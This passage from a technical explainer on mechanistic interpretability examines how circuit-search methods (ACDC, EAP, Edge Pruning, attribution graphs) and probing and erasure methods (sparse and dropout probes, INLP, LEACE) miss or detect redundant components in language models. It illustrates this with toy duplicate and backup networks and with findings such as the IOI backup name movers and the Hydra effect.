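The other correction, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. Suppose a neuron's direct effect is 1 and its effect through later layers is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. GradDrop repeats the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averages the absolute values. Blocking the layer responsible for the −0.9 leaves only the direct effect.

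Cancellation also occurs when later components compensate for a missing one, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that GradDrop may partly help in this case. Suppose a head in a 12-layer model has a direct effect of 1, and a single later layer would make up the whole loss if the head were removed. The head's total effect is 0. If the gradients capture the compensation accurately, GradDrop's estimate is 1 with that layer blocked and 0 otherwise. GradDrop divides the sum of these estimates by the number of layers minus one, so the head scores 1/11. This score is low but could still rank the head above components that do nothing. GradDrop still gives a score of 0 to a backup that is inactive on both inputs.

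Neither correction finds the duplicates. The slope at a saturated OR gate stays at 0 whichever layer GradDrop blocks, and recomputing attention doesn't help when the saturation is in an MLP. Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how much compute it took to find the components with the largest true single-component effects, so leaving out a duplicate with no individual effect didn't count as a mistake.

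They also check for components that AtP\* might have missed, and this check can pick up redundancy. They noise random subsets of the lower-ranked components, including each component with probability p, and then compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with the average effect of those that don't. In either toy network, a subset containing A changes the output only if it also contains B, which happens with probability p. Subsets without A change nothing, so A and B each score p rather than 0. Kramár and colleagues treat such interactions as a small bias because they want each component's individual effect, but a researcher looking for redundancy could use them as a signal. The signal weakens quickly as copies are added, since with three copies each would score only p².

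EAP-IG, a variant of EAP, finds duplicates because it uses integrated gradients instead of the slope at a single point. It gives A and B the same score, about 1/2, so a cutoff keeps both or neither, whereas ACDC always keeps exactly one. However, EAP-IG still gives B a score of 0 in the backup network.

### Learned masks

Edge Pruning gives every edge a mask between 0 and 1. An edge carries its normal value when its mask is 1, the value from the corrupted input when its mask is 0, and a mixture of the two in between. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to minimize the difference from the full model's output plus a penalty for keeping edges. Each mask ends up as 0 or 1.

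A simplified mask search shows what happens at an OR gate. Let a and b be the masks on inputs A and B, so that the output is Y = min(1, a + b), and let the search minimise (1 − Y) + λ(a + b), where the penalty size λ is less than 1. Suppose the search starts at a = 1 and b = 0.8. While a + b is above 1, lowering the masks doesn't change Y, so the penalty pulls both down at the same rate. They stop at a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, because lowering either one further would increase 1 − Y by more than it reduced the penalty. Rounding the masks to 0 or 1 then keeps A and removes B.

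Swapping the starting values would have kept B instead. If λ were above 1, the penalty for keeping even one edge would exceed the penalty for losing the behaviour, so the method would remove both edges. In practice, Edge Pruning samples its masks randomly from a distribution that favours 0 and 1, but Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied it to a toy OR gate. It kept one input, and the initial mask values determined which.

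In the backup network, a mask search has two equally good solutions. It can keep the path from X through A to Y, or it can cut the edge from A to B, which turns B on, and keep the path from X through B to Y. Each path has two edges and reproduces the output perfectly, so the search could return the path through B, which the intact network doesn't use. Pruning edge by edge from the output avoids this error.

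### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic presented in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), trace how a model arrives at its answer to a single prompt. The researchers first train a transcoder, which replaces the model's MLP layers and reproduces their output using many features, few of which are active at once. The graph contains the features active on the prompt. Each edge between features shows how much one adds to the other's input, with the attention patterns held fixed.

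An edge therefore measures a share of a sum, before any cap applies. In the duplicate network, A and B each supply 1 of a total of 2, so both appear with equal edges, but the graph doesn't show that either alone would have been enough. Duplicates can also be hidden if the transcoder represents both with a single feature, or if one falls below the cutoff when researchers prune the graph to make it readable.

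A dormant backup doesn't appear in the graph, because inactive features have no nodes. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge this limitation, which matters because a feature's inactivity can be part of the explanation, for instance when another feature suppresses it.

### Searching in both directions

Since noising misses inputs to OR gates and denoising misses inputs to AND gates, Chen and colleagues propose running each search in both directions. For ACDC, they add the changes in KL divergence from the noising and denoising tests and compare the total with the threshold. For EAP, they add a gradient taken on the normal input to one taken on the corrupted input. At an OR gate, the gradient on the corrupted input isn't 0, because neither of the gate's inputs is on yet. For Edge Pruning, they train a separate set of masks for each direction and average them, because optimising both objectives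 together can make the gradients interfere.

Running the two searches separately also lets Chen and colleagues label the gates. They count an edge as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER gate if both do. This works only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that the smaller denoising circuit leaves out, and these will be mislabeled as AND edges. They checked this on the IOI task by comparing a 100-edge noising circuit with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. The labels were most reliable when the sizes roughly matched.

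They then tested the labels in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component and measuring the change in KL divergence, with 30 repetitions per component. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. These results match the definitions, but the single-edge results partly follow from how the labels were assigned, because an edge gets the OR label only if the noising search didn't find it important.

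In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues used ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on three tasks in GPT-2 small. The tasks were IOI, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and completing "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". They compared circuits of equal size, at 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuits were more complete by the removal test. The difference was largest for EAP, as expected, because EAP with noising finds no OR edges.

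They also ran each search with 30 random seeds and calculated the Hamming distance between every pair of circuits, meaning the number of edges found in only one of the two. Noising circuits differed more from run to run than combined circuits did. The table shows how much larger the average distance was for noising alone on the IOI task.

| Search method | 100 edges | 1,000 edges | 5,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
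| ACDC | 3.4 | 21.8 | 127 |
| EAP | 0.6 | 4.7 | 14.5 |
| Edge Pruning | 8.4 | 89.6 | 509.5 |

Chen and colleagues attribute this to OR gates, where ACDC's testing order or Edge Pruning's initial masks determine which input is kept. The gap grows with circuit size, which they suggest is because larger circuits contain more OR gates. As a share of circuit size, however, it hardly grows, staying between about 2% and 3.5% for ACDC and between 8% and just over 10% for Edge Pruning. Some of Edge Pruning's improvement may also come from averaging two sets of masks, which would reduce random variation even in a network with no OR gates.

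A method can find the same circuit on every run and still miss components. EAP's circuits varied least from run to run, but with noising it misses every input to an OR gate. It would therefore omit both A and B in the duplicate network every time.

Chen and colleagues matched the IOI edges found by ACDC to the functions Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. The most interesting result for redundancy is that inputs to the same OR gate almost always had the same function. For example, several induction heads, which detect repeated patterns, fed the same S-inhibition head, which steers later heads away from the repeated name.

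AND gates usually combined different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both a head that detects repeated tokens and a head that looks at the previous token. This supports reading the OR gates as real duplicates, since interchangeable heads ought to do the same job. It is also some evidence for simultaneous overdetermination, which Mueller said nobody had yet shown in a large language model, although the evidence comes from one task in a small model.

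The search method affects how common this redundancy appears. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR edges. Chen and colleagues attribute this to OR edges contributing the least to the output. ADDER gates contributed the most.

Chen and colleagues concede that the practical benefit is hard to demonstrate, because the combined circuits are about as faithful as the noising circuits. EAP is an exception, since noising alone can leave its circuit without any input to an OR gate. Under their theory, the other two methods should not improve, because one input is enough for an OR gate. They suggest that the labels could matter for editing models. If one task needs an edge that another needs removed, knowing that the first task has an alternative would resolve the conflict.

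The paper doesn't test the method on a fully dormant backup, but the backup network illustrates what would happen. Noising A's edge to Y reduces the output to 0, and denoising it restores the output, so the edge is labeled ADDER. B's edge carries 0 on both inputs, so neither noising nor denoising detects it. The combined circuit therefore contains only A, and the label doesn't show that A has a backup.

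Testing whole components one at a time would at least hint at a missing backup. Removing A has no effect because B compensates, while restoring A recovers the output, so A would look like an OR input with no partner. Researchers who found such an input could then search for the backup.

Some of the IOI heads that Wang and colleagues called backups appear in the OR circuit. This suggests that they are partly active in the normal run, or that ACDC's earlier removals had already activated them.

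### What a minimal circuit guarantees

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four kinds of minimal circuit, each stricter than the one before. All four must pass a chosen test of faithfulness.

- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful.
- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single component makes it unfaithful.
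- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of components makes it unfaithful.
- A cardinally minimal circuit is as small as any faithful circuit can be.

They illustrate these with a network of six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The output is the XOR of all six components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Component v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The duplicated components cancel out, so the network's output is always x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if its output is x₂ on every input.

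The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ breaks it. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal because removing any one component breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is faithful by itself. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is faithful because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) equals x₂, and it is subset-minimal because neither component works alone. Only {v₁} is cardinally minimal.

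None of the four definitions shows whether an excluded component could have helped produce the answer. The circuit {v₁} leaves out v₂, v₃, v₄ and v₅, which can produce the answer in pairs, and v₆, which can't contribute. In the duplicate network, {A} satisfies all four definitions, while {A, B} fails even the weakest because removing either component alone doesn't break the circuit. But {A, B} passes Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion, which lets a researcher remove B before testing A.

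That leniency has a drawback, which Niels and Iván show in a blog post, *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*. In their example, component A performs a task perfectly, a second component always outputs +1, and a third always outputs −1. The model adds all three outputs, so the constants cancel. If only one constant is present, the answer is wrong.

Removing a component here means setting it to zero, so the circuit made of A and +1 is unfaithful. It is also incomplete by Wang and colleagues' definition, because their completeness test includes the case where nothing is removed, which is the test for faithfulness. Taking out +1 makes the circuit complete. An "incomplete" circuit can therefore contain too many components, and a poor completeness score alone doesn't show whether to add components or remove them.

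The minimality criterion also fails on this example. The full set of A, +1 and −1 is faithful, complete and minimal, because removing any one of the three makes the answer wrong. But {A} alone also meets all three criteria. In Hadad and colleagues' terms, the larger circuit is locally minimal but not subset-minimal, so testing groups of components would reveal the problem. The result also depends on how the researcher divides the network into components. If the two constants count as one component, removing it changes nothing, and the full set is no longer minimal.

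The example relies on zero ablation. Mean ablation would leave a perfectly constant component unchanged, so the circuit made of A and +1 would work. Niels and Iván argue that the problem persists when the components are only roughly constant. They also object that the completeness formula covers only removing parts of a circuit, not adding them. This objection seems overstated for redundancy, since removing A from both the circuit and the model reveals a missing duplicate. In their own backup example, the formula requires every backup head, which they call a debatable design decision.

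The kind of minimality a search achieves depends on how it removes components. Hadad and colleagues show that repeating a greedy search until no single component can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit. A single pass guarantees a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Faithfulness isn't monotonic in the XOR network, where {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} isn't, or in any model with components that work against the behaviour, as in the IOI circuit.

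Hadad and colleagues' other guarantees concern faithfulness. An input-robust circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full model's output for every input in a continuous region, such as all slightly altered versions of an image. A patching-robust circuit's output stays within that distance whatever values the excluded components take, as long as some input in a chosen region could produce those values. To prove these guarantees, the researchers attach a copy of the circuit to the full network and run a verifier, a program that can prove a property for every input in a region, not just a sample.

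They tested the approach on four small image-processing networks. When they found circuits by checking sampled inputs, only 9.5% to 46.5% were robust across the surrounding region, depending on the dataset. The verified circuits were all robust and only slightly larger, but they took far longer to find. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the search took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second. Current verifiers can't handle large language models.

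Patching robustness constrains the excluded components, and with a wide enough region it would detect an active duplicate. Take the circuit {A} in the duplicate network. At X = 1, B can take any value without changing the output, so the circuit passes. At X = 0, the full network outputs 0, but giving B its value from X = 1 makes the circuit output 1, so {A} fails and only {A, B} passes. The test therefore has to cover both inputs, and a region of slight variations on a single image may never include one where the behaviour is absent. Even a test that covers both inputs would miss a dormant backup, because the backup outputs 0 on both.

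One of Hadad and colleagues' algorithms also reveals some redundancy as a by-product. To find the smallest circuit, it first looks for disabling sets, which they call blocking sets. If faithfulness is monotonic, the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. In both toy networks, the final circuit contains only one of A and B, but the list of blocking sets includes {A, B}, so a researcher who kept the list would know about both. In their experiments, the algorithm tried groups of up to three components, so it would miss a function with four or more interchangeable copies.

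## Probes that look for a few informative neurons

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. They run labelled text through the network, record the activations at one layer, and fit the classifier to the labels. If it is accurate on new text, those activations contain information about the property. Unlike a circuit search, probing neither changes the network nor estimates what a change would do.

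A probe may find information that the network doesn't use, because the probe has its own weights, which needn't match how later layers read the activations. To locate the information, researchers often look for the few neurons a probe needs most. If several neurons carry the same information, the probe can do without most of them, so this search leaves out redundant neurons, much as a search for a small circuit leaves out redundant components.

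### How a penalty divides weight between copies

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activation, h, and the best prediction is wh for some positive number w. The probe computes (w_A + w_B)h, so any two weights that add up to w predict equally well. How w is divided between the two neurons therefore depends on the penalty that researchers add to keep the weights small.

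An L2 penalty, proportional to w_A² + w_B², favours splitting a total weight w evenly between neurons A and B, because two weights of w/2 give w²/2 while a single weight of w gives w². Sparse probes use an L1 penalty, proportional to |w_A| + |w_B|, because it pushes most weights to exactly zero. This penalty is the same however the two neurons share the weight, so the split depends on the training algorithm. An algorithm that starts from zero and adjusts one weight at a time will put all the weight on whichever neuron it reaches first.

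Real neurons are rarely identical, but under an L1 penalty even a small difference is enough to put all the weight on one of them. If B's activation is always 1.1 times A's, B can produce the same output with a slightly smaller weight, so the probe uses only B. The L2 penalty still splits the weight, with about 0.45w for A and 0.50w for B.

Top-k selection ranks the neurons by some score and keeps the best k, so with k = 1 it drops at least one of two identical neurons. The elastic net adds the L1 and L2 penalties, and the L2 penalty splits the weight evenly between identical neurons. Both copies stay in the probe, but each ranks lower than it would alone. For example, four copies that share a weight of 1 get 0.25 each and rank below an unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.3, so a cutoff between 0.25 and 0.3 drops all four.

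A sparse probe can miss a copy that the network uses or select one that it doesn't. Suppose neurons A and B encode the same property, but the next layer reads only A. A probe that selects only B makes both errors, and a researcher who then ablates B will see no change and may conclude that the network doesn't use the property at all. A probe that spreads its weight over both neurons includes the useless one but doesn't miss the useful one. B isn't an active duplicate, because the network doesn't use it, but the probe's training data wouldn't show this.

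In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) made an early measurement of how few neurons a probe needs. They studied the language models BERT and XLNet and counted every entry in a layer's output vector as a neuron, which gives BERT 9,984 across 13 layers. They trained an elastic-net probe on all of them, ranked the neurons by weight, and looked for the smallest top-ranked set that kept at least 97% of the full probe's performance. In BERT, 290 neurons were enough to tag parts of speech, 750 to mark phrases, and 10 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing.

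Dalvi and colleagues extract only one minimal set, because they say trying every combination is impossible, and count all other neurons as redundant or irrelevant. The result for parts of speech therefore doesn't show how many of the remaining 9,694 neurons are copies of the selected 290 and how many have nothing to do with parts of speech. It also measures what a newly trained classifier needs, and BERT itself may use different neurons.

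Another of their experiments comes closer to finding copies. They grouped neurons by how strongly their activations correlated, without using any task labels, and kept one random neuron from each group. This removed 85% of BERT's neurons, and the probes were as accurate as before. Since the choice within each group was random, its members seem to be interchangeable to a probe. However, the setting behind the 85% figure allowed neurons with a correlation of only about 0.3 to share a group, so many of them were not close copies. At a stricter setting, about 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same layer or neighbouring ones. Some of this is expected because each layer of a transformer passes on most of what it receives.

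### Dropout probes

Missing a redundant copy of information matters most when researchers use a probe to guide an intervention. In 2021, Tucker, Qian and Levy trained probes to predict a sentence's grammatical structure, or parse, from BERT's activations. For ambiguous sentences, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe predicted a different parse, then ran the remaining layers. This changed the original BERT's predictions but not those of a version fine-tuned to answer questions, which suggested that the fine-tuned version did not use syntax.

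*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) shows how such a result could be false. Suppose the activation vector contains two identical copies of the parse, and the model's later layers read only the first. The probe may learn to read only the second. Its output then doesn't depend on the first copy, so the gradient with respect to that copy is zero and the adjustment changes only the second. The probe now reads the new parse, but the later layers still read the old one and give the same answer.

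Their solution is to add dropout to the probe, which means setting a random share of its inputs to zero in each training batch. A probe that relies on one copy fails whenever dropout hides it, so training favours using both. For a linear probe with squared error, we can work out the effect exactly. If dropout hides each input with probability α and scales up the rest to compensate, it adds

α/(1 − α) · (w_A² + w_B²)h²

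to the expected error. This is an L2 penalty, so it splits the weight evenly. The probes in the experiments were three-layer networks, for which the formula is only a guide. Tucker and colleagues switched dropout off when they adjusted the activations, and the gradient then reached every copy that the probe had learned to read.

Researchers first checked whether BERT stores syntax redundantly. They estimated how much information the first half, the second half, and the whole of the 768-number activation vector at layer 4 contain about a word's depth in the parse tree. In the original BERT, the estimates were 2.2, 2.6 and 2.7 nats (a unit of information), respectively. If the halves had contained separate information, the whole vector would have contained about 4.8 nats. The halves therefore contain much of the same information, although this doesn't identify any particular neurons as copies.

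The main experiment used prompts whose answer depends on the parse, such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" In the question-answering model, changing the parse at layer 2 with an ordinary probe shifted the answer probabilities by at most 2%. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the shift was roughly 20%. Effects were smaller on two other kinds of ambiguous sentence, but every positive dropout rate still produced larger effects than no dropout. In the original BERT, probes that read word depth had little or no effect without dropout and a clear effect with it.

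Dropout made the probes less accurate, so better probes can't explain the difference. A more serious worry is that a dropout probe changes more of the activation vector, and a large enough change might alter the answers just by disrupting the model. Tucker and colleagues suspect something like this happened at the highest dropout rates, where the largest adjustments made the model's answers worse. But the answers generally moved towards the inserted parse, which random damage wouldn't cause. Inserting the correct parse also improved the model's answers to questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?"

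Two other versions of BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, showed no shift above 1% with any probe. This is limited evidence that they ignore syntax, because both gave the same answer to every prompt in that test.

### Counting rounds of removal

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) tests directly for remaining copies of the information. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear probe, remove the activations' component along the probe's direction, and train a new probe on what is left. They repeat this until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label.

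One test of INLP used word vectors for 7,500 male-associated, 7,500 female-associated and 7,500 neutral words. A linear probe could at first tell male from female words with 100% accuracy, but after 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy fell to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, because INLP removes only what a linear probe can read.

If a second probe succeeds, the first projection left some of the information behind. The number of rounds may not equal the number of copies, because it also depends on how each probe divides its weight among neurons. For the identical neurons A and B, an L1 probe that selects A needs two rounds, one to remove A and another to remove B. An L2 probe weights them equally, so removing its direction sets both to zero in one round. Ravfogel and colleagues used an L2 penalty in the word-vector experiment, so two exact copies would have counted as one.

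Noise can have the opposite effect. Suppose A and B carry the same signal, but the variance of B's noise is four times that of A's. The best linear probe weights them 4 to 1. Removing that direction leaves the combination A − 4B, where the signal doesn't cancel, so a second probe can still find it. A single projection is enough if it instead removes the direction that joins the average activations of the two classes. Here that direction weights A and B equally, so removing it leaves only A − B, where the signal cancels.

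*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares this one-step method, called mean projection, with the 35 rounds of INLP in the gender experiment. One projection hid gender from linear probes about as well and changed the rest of the representation space less. A long run of INLP can therefore result from a poor choice of directions as easily as from many copies of the property.

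The number of rounds also doesn't show whether the model uses the property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied INLP to BERT's final layer and measured how well the model could still predict each word. As a control, the study removed the same number of random directions. The table covers the setting where the word is visible in the input. BERT's accuracy in this setting is normally about 94%.

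| Property removed | Rounds | Directions removed, out of 768 | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy with random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations between words | 18 | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 13 | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 22 | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 7 | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 18 | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
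| End of a phrase | 11 | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Each round removes one direction per label, so properties with many labels use up the space quickly. For grammatical relations, this left almost nothing of the layer, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. The part-of-speech results are more informative because the gap from random removal is large.

A linear probe could identify phrase starts with 85% accuracy, and removing them took as many rounds as removing grammatical relations, but the removal didn't harm BERT's predictions. A neuron ranking for phrase starts at this layer would therefore select neurons whose information the final prediction step doesn't use. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers instead.

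### Erasing a property in one step

*LEACE* (2023) gives the exact condition for hiding a property from linear probes. No linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. (This holds for the usual training losses, which are convex.) The paper then derives a formula for the smallest edit that meets the condition, measured by the average squared change to the activations:

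r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the activation vector and μ is its average. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects them onto the directions that correlate with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x gives every class the same average activation.

For a property with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction after rescaling, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. This erases every linear copy in the layer, because any copy that a linear probe can read makes the class averages differ, and the edit makes those averages equal. The result therefore doesn't depend on which copy a probe used, but it also can't show how many copies there were. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes these two one-step methods for the kind of experiment that Elazar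 and colleagues ran with INLP.

Averages can be equal over a whole dataset but differ within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a set of biographies in which no linear probe can recover gender overall, but a probe trained only on the nurses' biographies could. Erasure could therefore miss a copy that is active only in some contexts.

Later layers can also recover a property after linear erasure. Suppose neurons a and b are each 1 or −1 at random, and the property is whether they are equal. Both neurons average 0 whether or not the property holds, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But the next MLP layer can compute ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b), which is 2 when they are equal and 0 when they aren't. A linear probe can then read the property, and so can the rest of the model.

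Elazar and colleagues found recovery of this kind in BERT. They removed the 12 part-of-speech types from one layer and trained new probes on the layers after it. When the words were visible, removal from one of the first seven layers left later probes only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual, while removal from the second half of the network left them 17 to 46 points less accurate. When the model had to guess a hidden word, the pattern reversed, and later layers recovered little after a removal from layer 2.

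If a model's behaviour survives erasing a property at one layer, the model may still depend on that property, because later layers may rebuild it. *LEACE* addresses this with concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer in turn, so that each erasure removes whatever the previous layer rebuilt in linear form. The paper uses concept scrubbing to measure how much language models rely on part-of-speech information.

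### Removing a neuron or removing a direction

Erasure removes a direction, which many neurons can share. If ten neurons each add 0.1 times the same vector to the residual stream, ablating one neuron removes a tenth of the signal, while projecting out the vector's direction removes all of it.

In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a language model with 125 million parameters and compared the two interventions in it. Part of each MLP layer consists of units with a readable logical form, either "A and B" or "A and not B". One unit in the first layer separates common function words and punctuation from content words such as "Nintendo". Ablating the unit's output changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats, so a test that ablates single units would have discarded it.

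Oskin then projected the distinction between function and content words out of the whole layer's output. This increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal length, and the damage was 1.6 times as large at function words as elsewhere. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the increase was 228 times that of a random direction, and the damage was 4.2 times as concentrated where the feature applied. He concludes that many units carry each feature. This fits his finding that removing all the logical units together did more damage than the total from removing them one layer at a time.

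The ratios don't measure the size of the loss. A random direction may carry very little of a layer's activity, so even 148 times its effect could be modest. Any direction along which activations vary a lot would probably also have a larger effect than a random one, whatever it represents. The damage is concentrated at the relevant words, which is better evidence that the features themselves matter. The study is also a single-author preprint about an unusual architecture, so the numbers may not apply to standard models.

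Removing a direction can also miss copies. If A and B write the same signal along different directions, projecting out A's direction leaves B's copy intact. To remove both copies, a researcher would have to find B's direction as well, or equalise the class averages as LEACE does.

### Judging sets of heads with a probe

A circuit search can also use a probe in place of the model's own output. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, use one to score sets of attention heads in the language model Gemma-9B. The tasks are to tell correct examples from incorrect ones in grammar, arithmetic and word problems. After ablating some heads, they compress the final layer's activations at the last token to at most five dimensions and train a linear classifier to separate the two classes, using its accuracy as the score. A high score shows that the answer is still present in the final layer,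 but not that the model would give it.

They look for what they call a minimum sufficient head circuit, the smallest set H from which any K heads are enough. To test this, they leave everything outside H switched on, ablate H, and restore K of its heads. The score must then reach

S(B) + ε · (S(M) − S(B))

where S(M) is the intact model's score and S(B) is the score of a baseline with all the candidate heads ablated. In the experiments, K was 10 and ε was 0.25. For arithmetic, the intact model scored 0.99 and the score after ablating the most critical quarter of the layers was 0.55, which puts the threshold at about 0.66. So a "sufficient" set of heads may restore only a quarter of what the ablation destroyed.

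This condition alone is too easy to meet. Any set of exactly K heads passes, because restoring all of them recovers the intact model. Chowdhary and colleagues also require that the heads outside H contribute little on their own, which makes the definition relevant to redundancy.

With K = 1, the set {A} fails in the duplicate network, where either A or B is enough, because B is outside the set and still produces the answer. The set {A, B} passes because no component outside it produces the answer and restoring either head is enough. {A, B} also passes in the backup network, since B turns on when it is restored without A. The definition therefore keeps both components in each network, while a search for the smallest sufficient circuit would keep only one. However, the definition doesn't distinguish a duplicate from a backup.

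The definition works less well if the behaviour also needs a third head, C. Then {C} and {A, B} are both minimal disabling sets, as described earlier. Because the definition selects only the smallest set, the result is {C}, which omits both duplicates, A and B.

The search algorithm is likely to discard duplicates even when the definition would keep them. It first ablates windows of five neighbouring layers and rates each layer by the smallest drop in score from any window that contains it. If A and B are in different layers, there is usually a window that includes A's layer but not B's. Ablating that window doesn't lower the score, because B still works, so A's layer gets a low rating. B's layer gets a low rating for the same reason, and the algorithm would then discard both layers before testing individual heads, unless other heads in them mattered. Duplicates in the same layer avoid this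 problem because any window that contains one also contains the other.

Across 20 trials, the search found somewhat different heads for the same task. Chowdhary and colleagues suggest that Gemma-9B may contain several distinct circuits that do the same job. That is plausible, but the search tries only ten random subsets of heads at each step, so its results would vary somewhat even in a model without duplicates.

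## What happens when a component is removed and others compensate

The methods described so far tend to miss dormant backups. Wang and colleagues found the first examples by accident in 2022, while checking their IOI circuit for missing heads. Later studies measured how much of a removed component's contribution is recovered, and found that much of the recovery doesn't come from backups.

### The backup heads in the IOI circuit

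Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 produce most of the answer in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from 0.) At the end of the sentence, they attend mainly to the name that appears only once and copy it to the output, so Wang and colleagues call them name movers. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed names through each head's weights. The input name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

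Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to the correct name but lower its logit. They are called negative name movers.

Each type of head in the circuit had several copies, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together to see whether they had missed any others. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with the name movers still ablated, the direct effects of the other heads had changed. Heads that had slightly raised the logit difference were now its main source. The negative heads now lowered it by less, and head 10.7 raised it.

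They kept the eight contributing heads that had an effect above 2% and didn't already belong to another group, and called them backup name movers. Four of these (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend and copy much as the name movers do. The other four are less obviously replacements, since 10.2 and 11.9 copy both names equally, 11.2 favours the wrong name, and 9.7 attends to the second mention of the wrong name. The selection was somewhat arbitrary, and the exact choice of backups made little difference to the circuit's behaviour. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for backups more systematically, using the same idea of ablating first and then looking for what has changed.

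The backups make up eight of the circuit's 26 heads and matter for completeness. When the name movers are removed, the circuit with the backups still works, as the full model does, while the simpler circuit without them fails. But the two circuits did about equally badly in the step-by-step search for the worst set of heads to remove.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a larger model on a different task. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". They ablated whole attention or MLP layers by replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts from the same set.

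Researchers measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer. They calculated the direct effect by converting the layer's output straight into logits, and measured the total effect by ablating the layer. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer also removes an input that later layers may need. Instead, the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers, and the two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

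The difference came from later layers changing their output. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

The MLP layers compensated differently. Late MLP layers often lowered the top answer's logit in the normal run, and they lowered it by less after the ablation. Attention did more of the compensating after ablations early in the network, but after an ablation at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

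In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating these layers therefore still does harm, but much less than their direct effects suggest. The compensation there was also quite predictable from the direct effect, with a linear fit explaining 92% of the variance at layer 23.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Both of these studies used narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, which is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated single attention heads on the kind of text that the models had been trained on. They define

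self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit when they ablate a head, and ΔDE is the change in that head's own direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablation reduces it to about 0, so that ΔDE is −0.5. If the correct token's logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The self-repair formula detects components that change when another is missing, but not active duplicates. In the toy backup network, A has a direct effect of 1, but removing it leaves the output unchanged, so self-repair is 0 − (−1) = 1. In the toy duplicate network, removing A also leaves the output unchanged, but A's direct effect is 0 because of the cap, so self-repair is 0.

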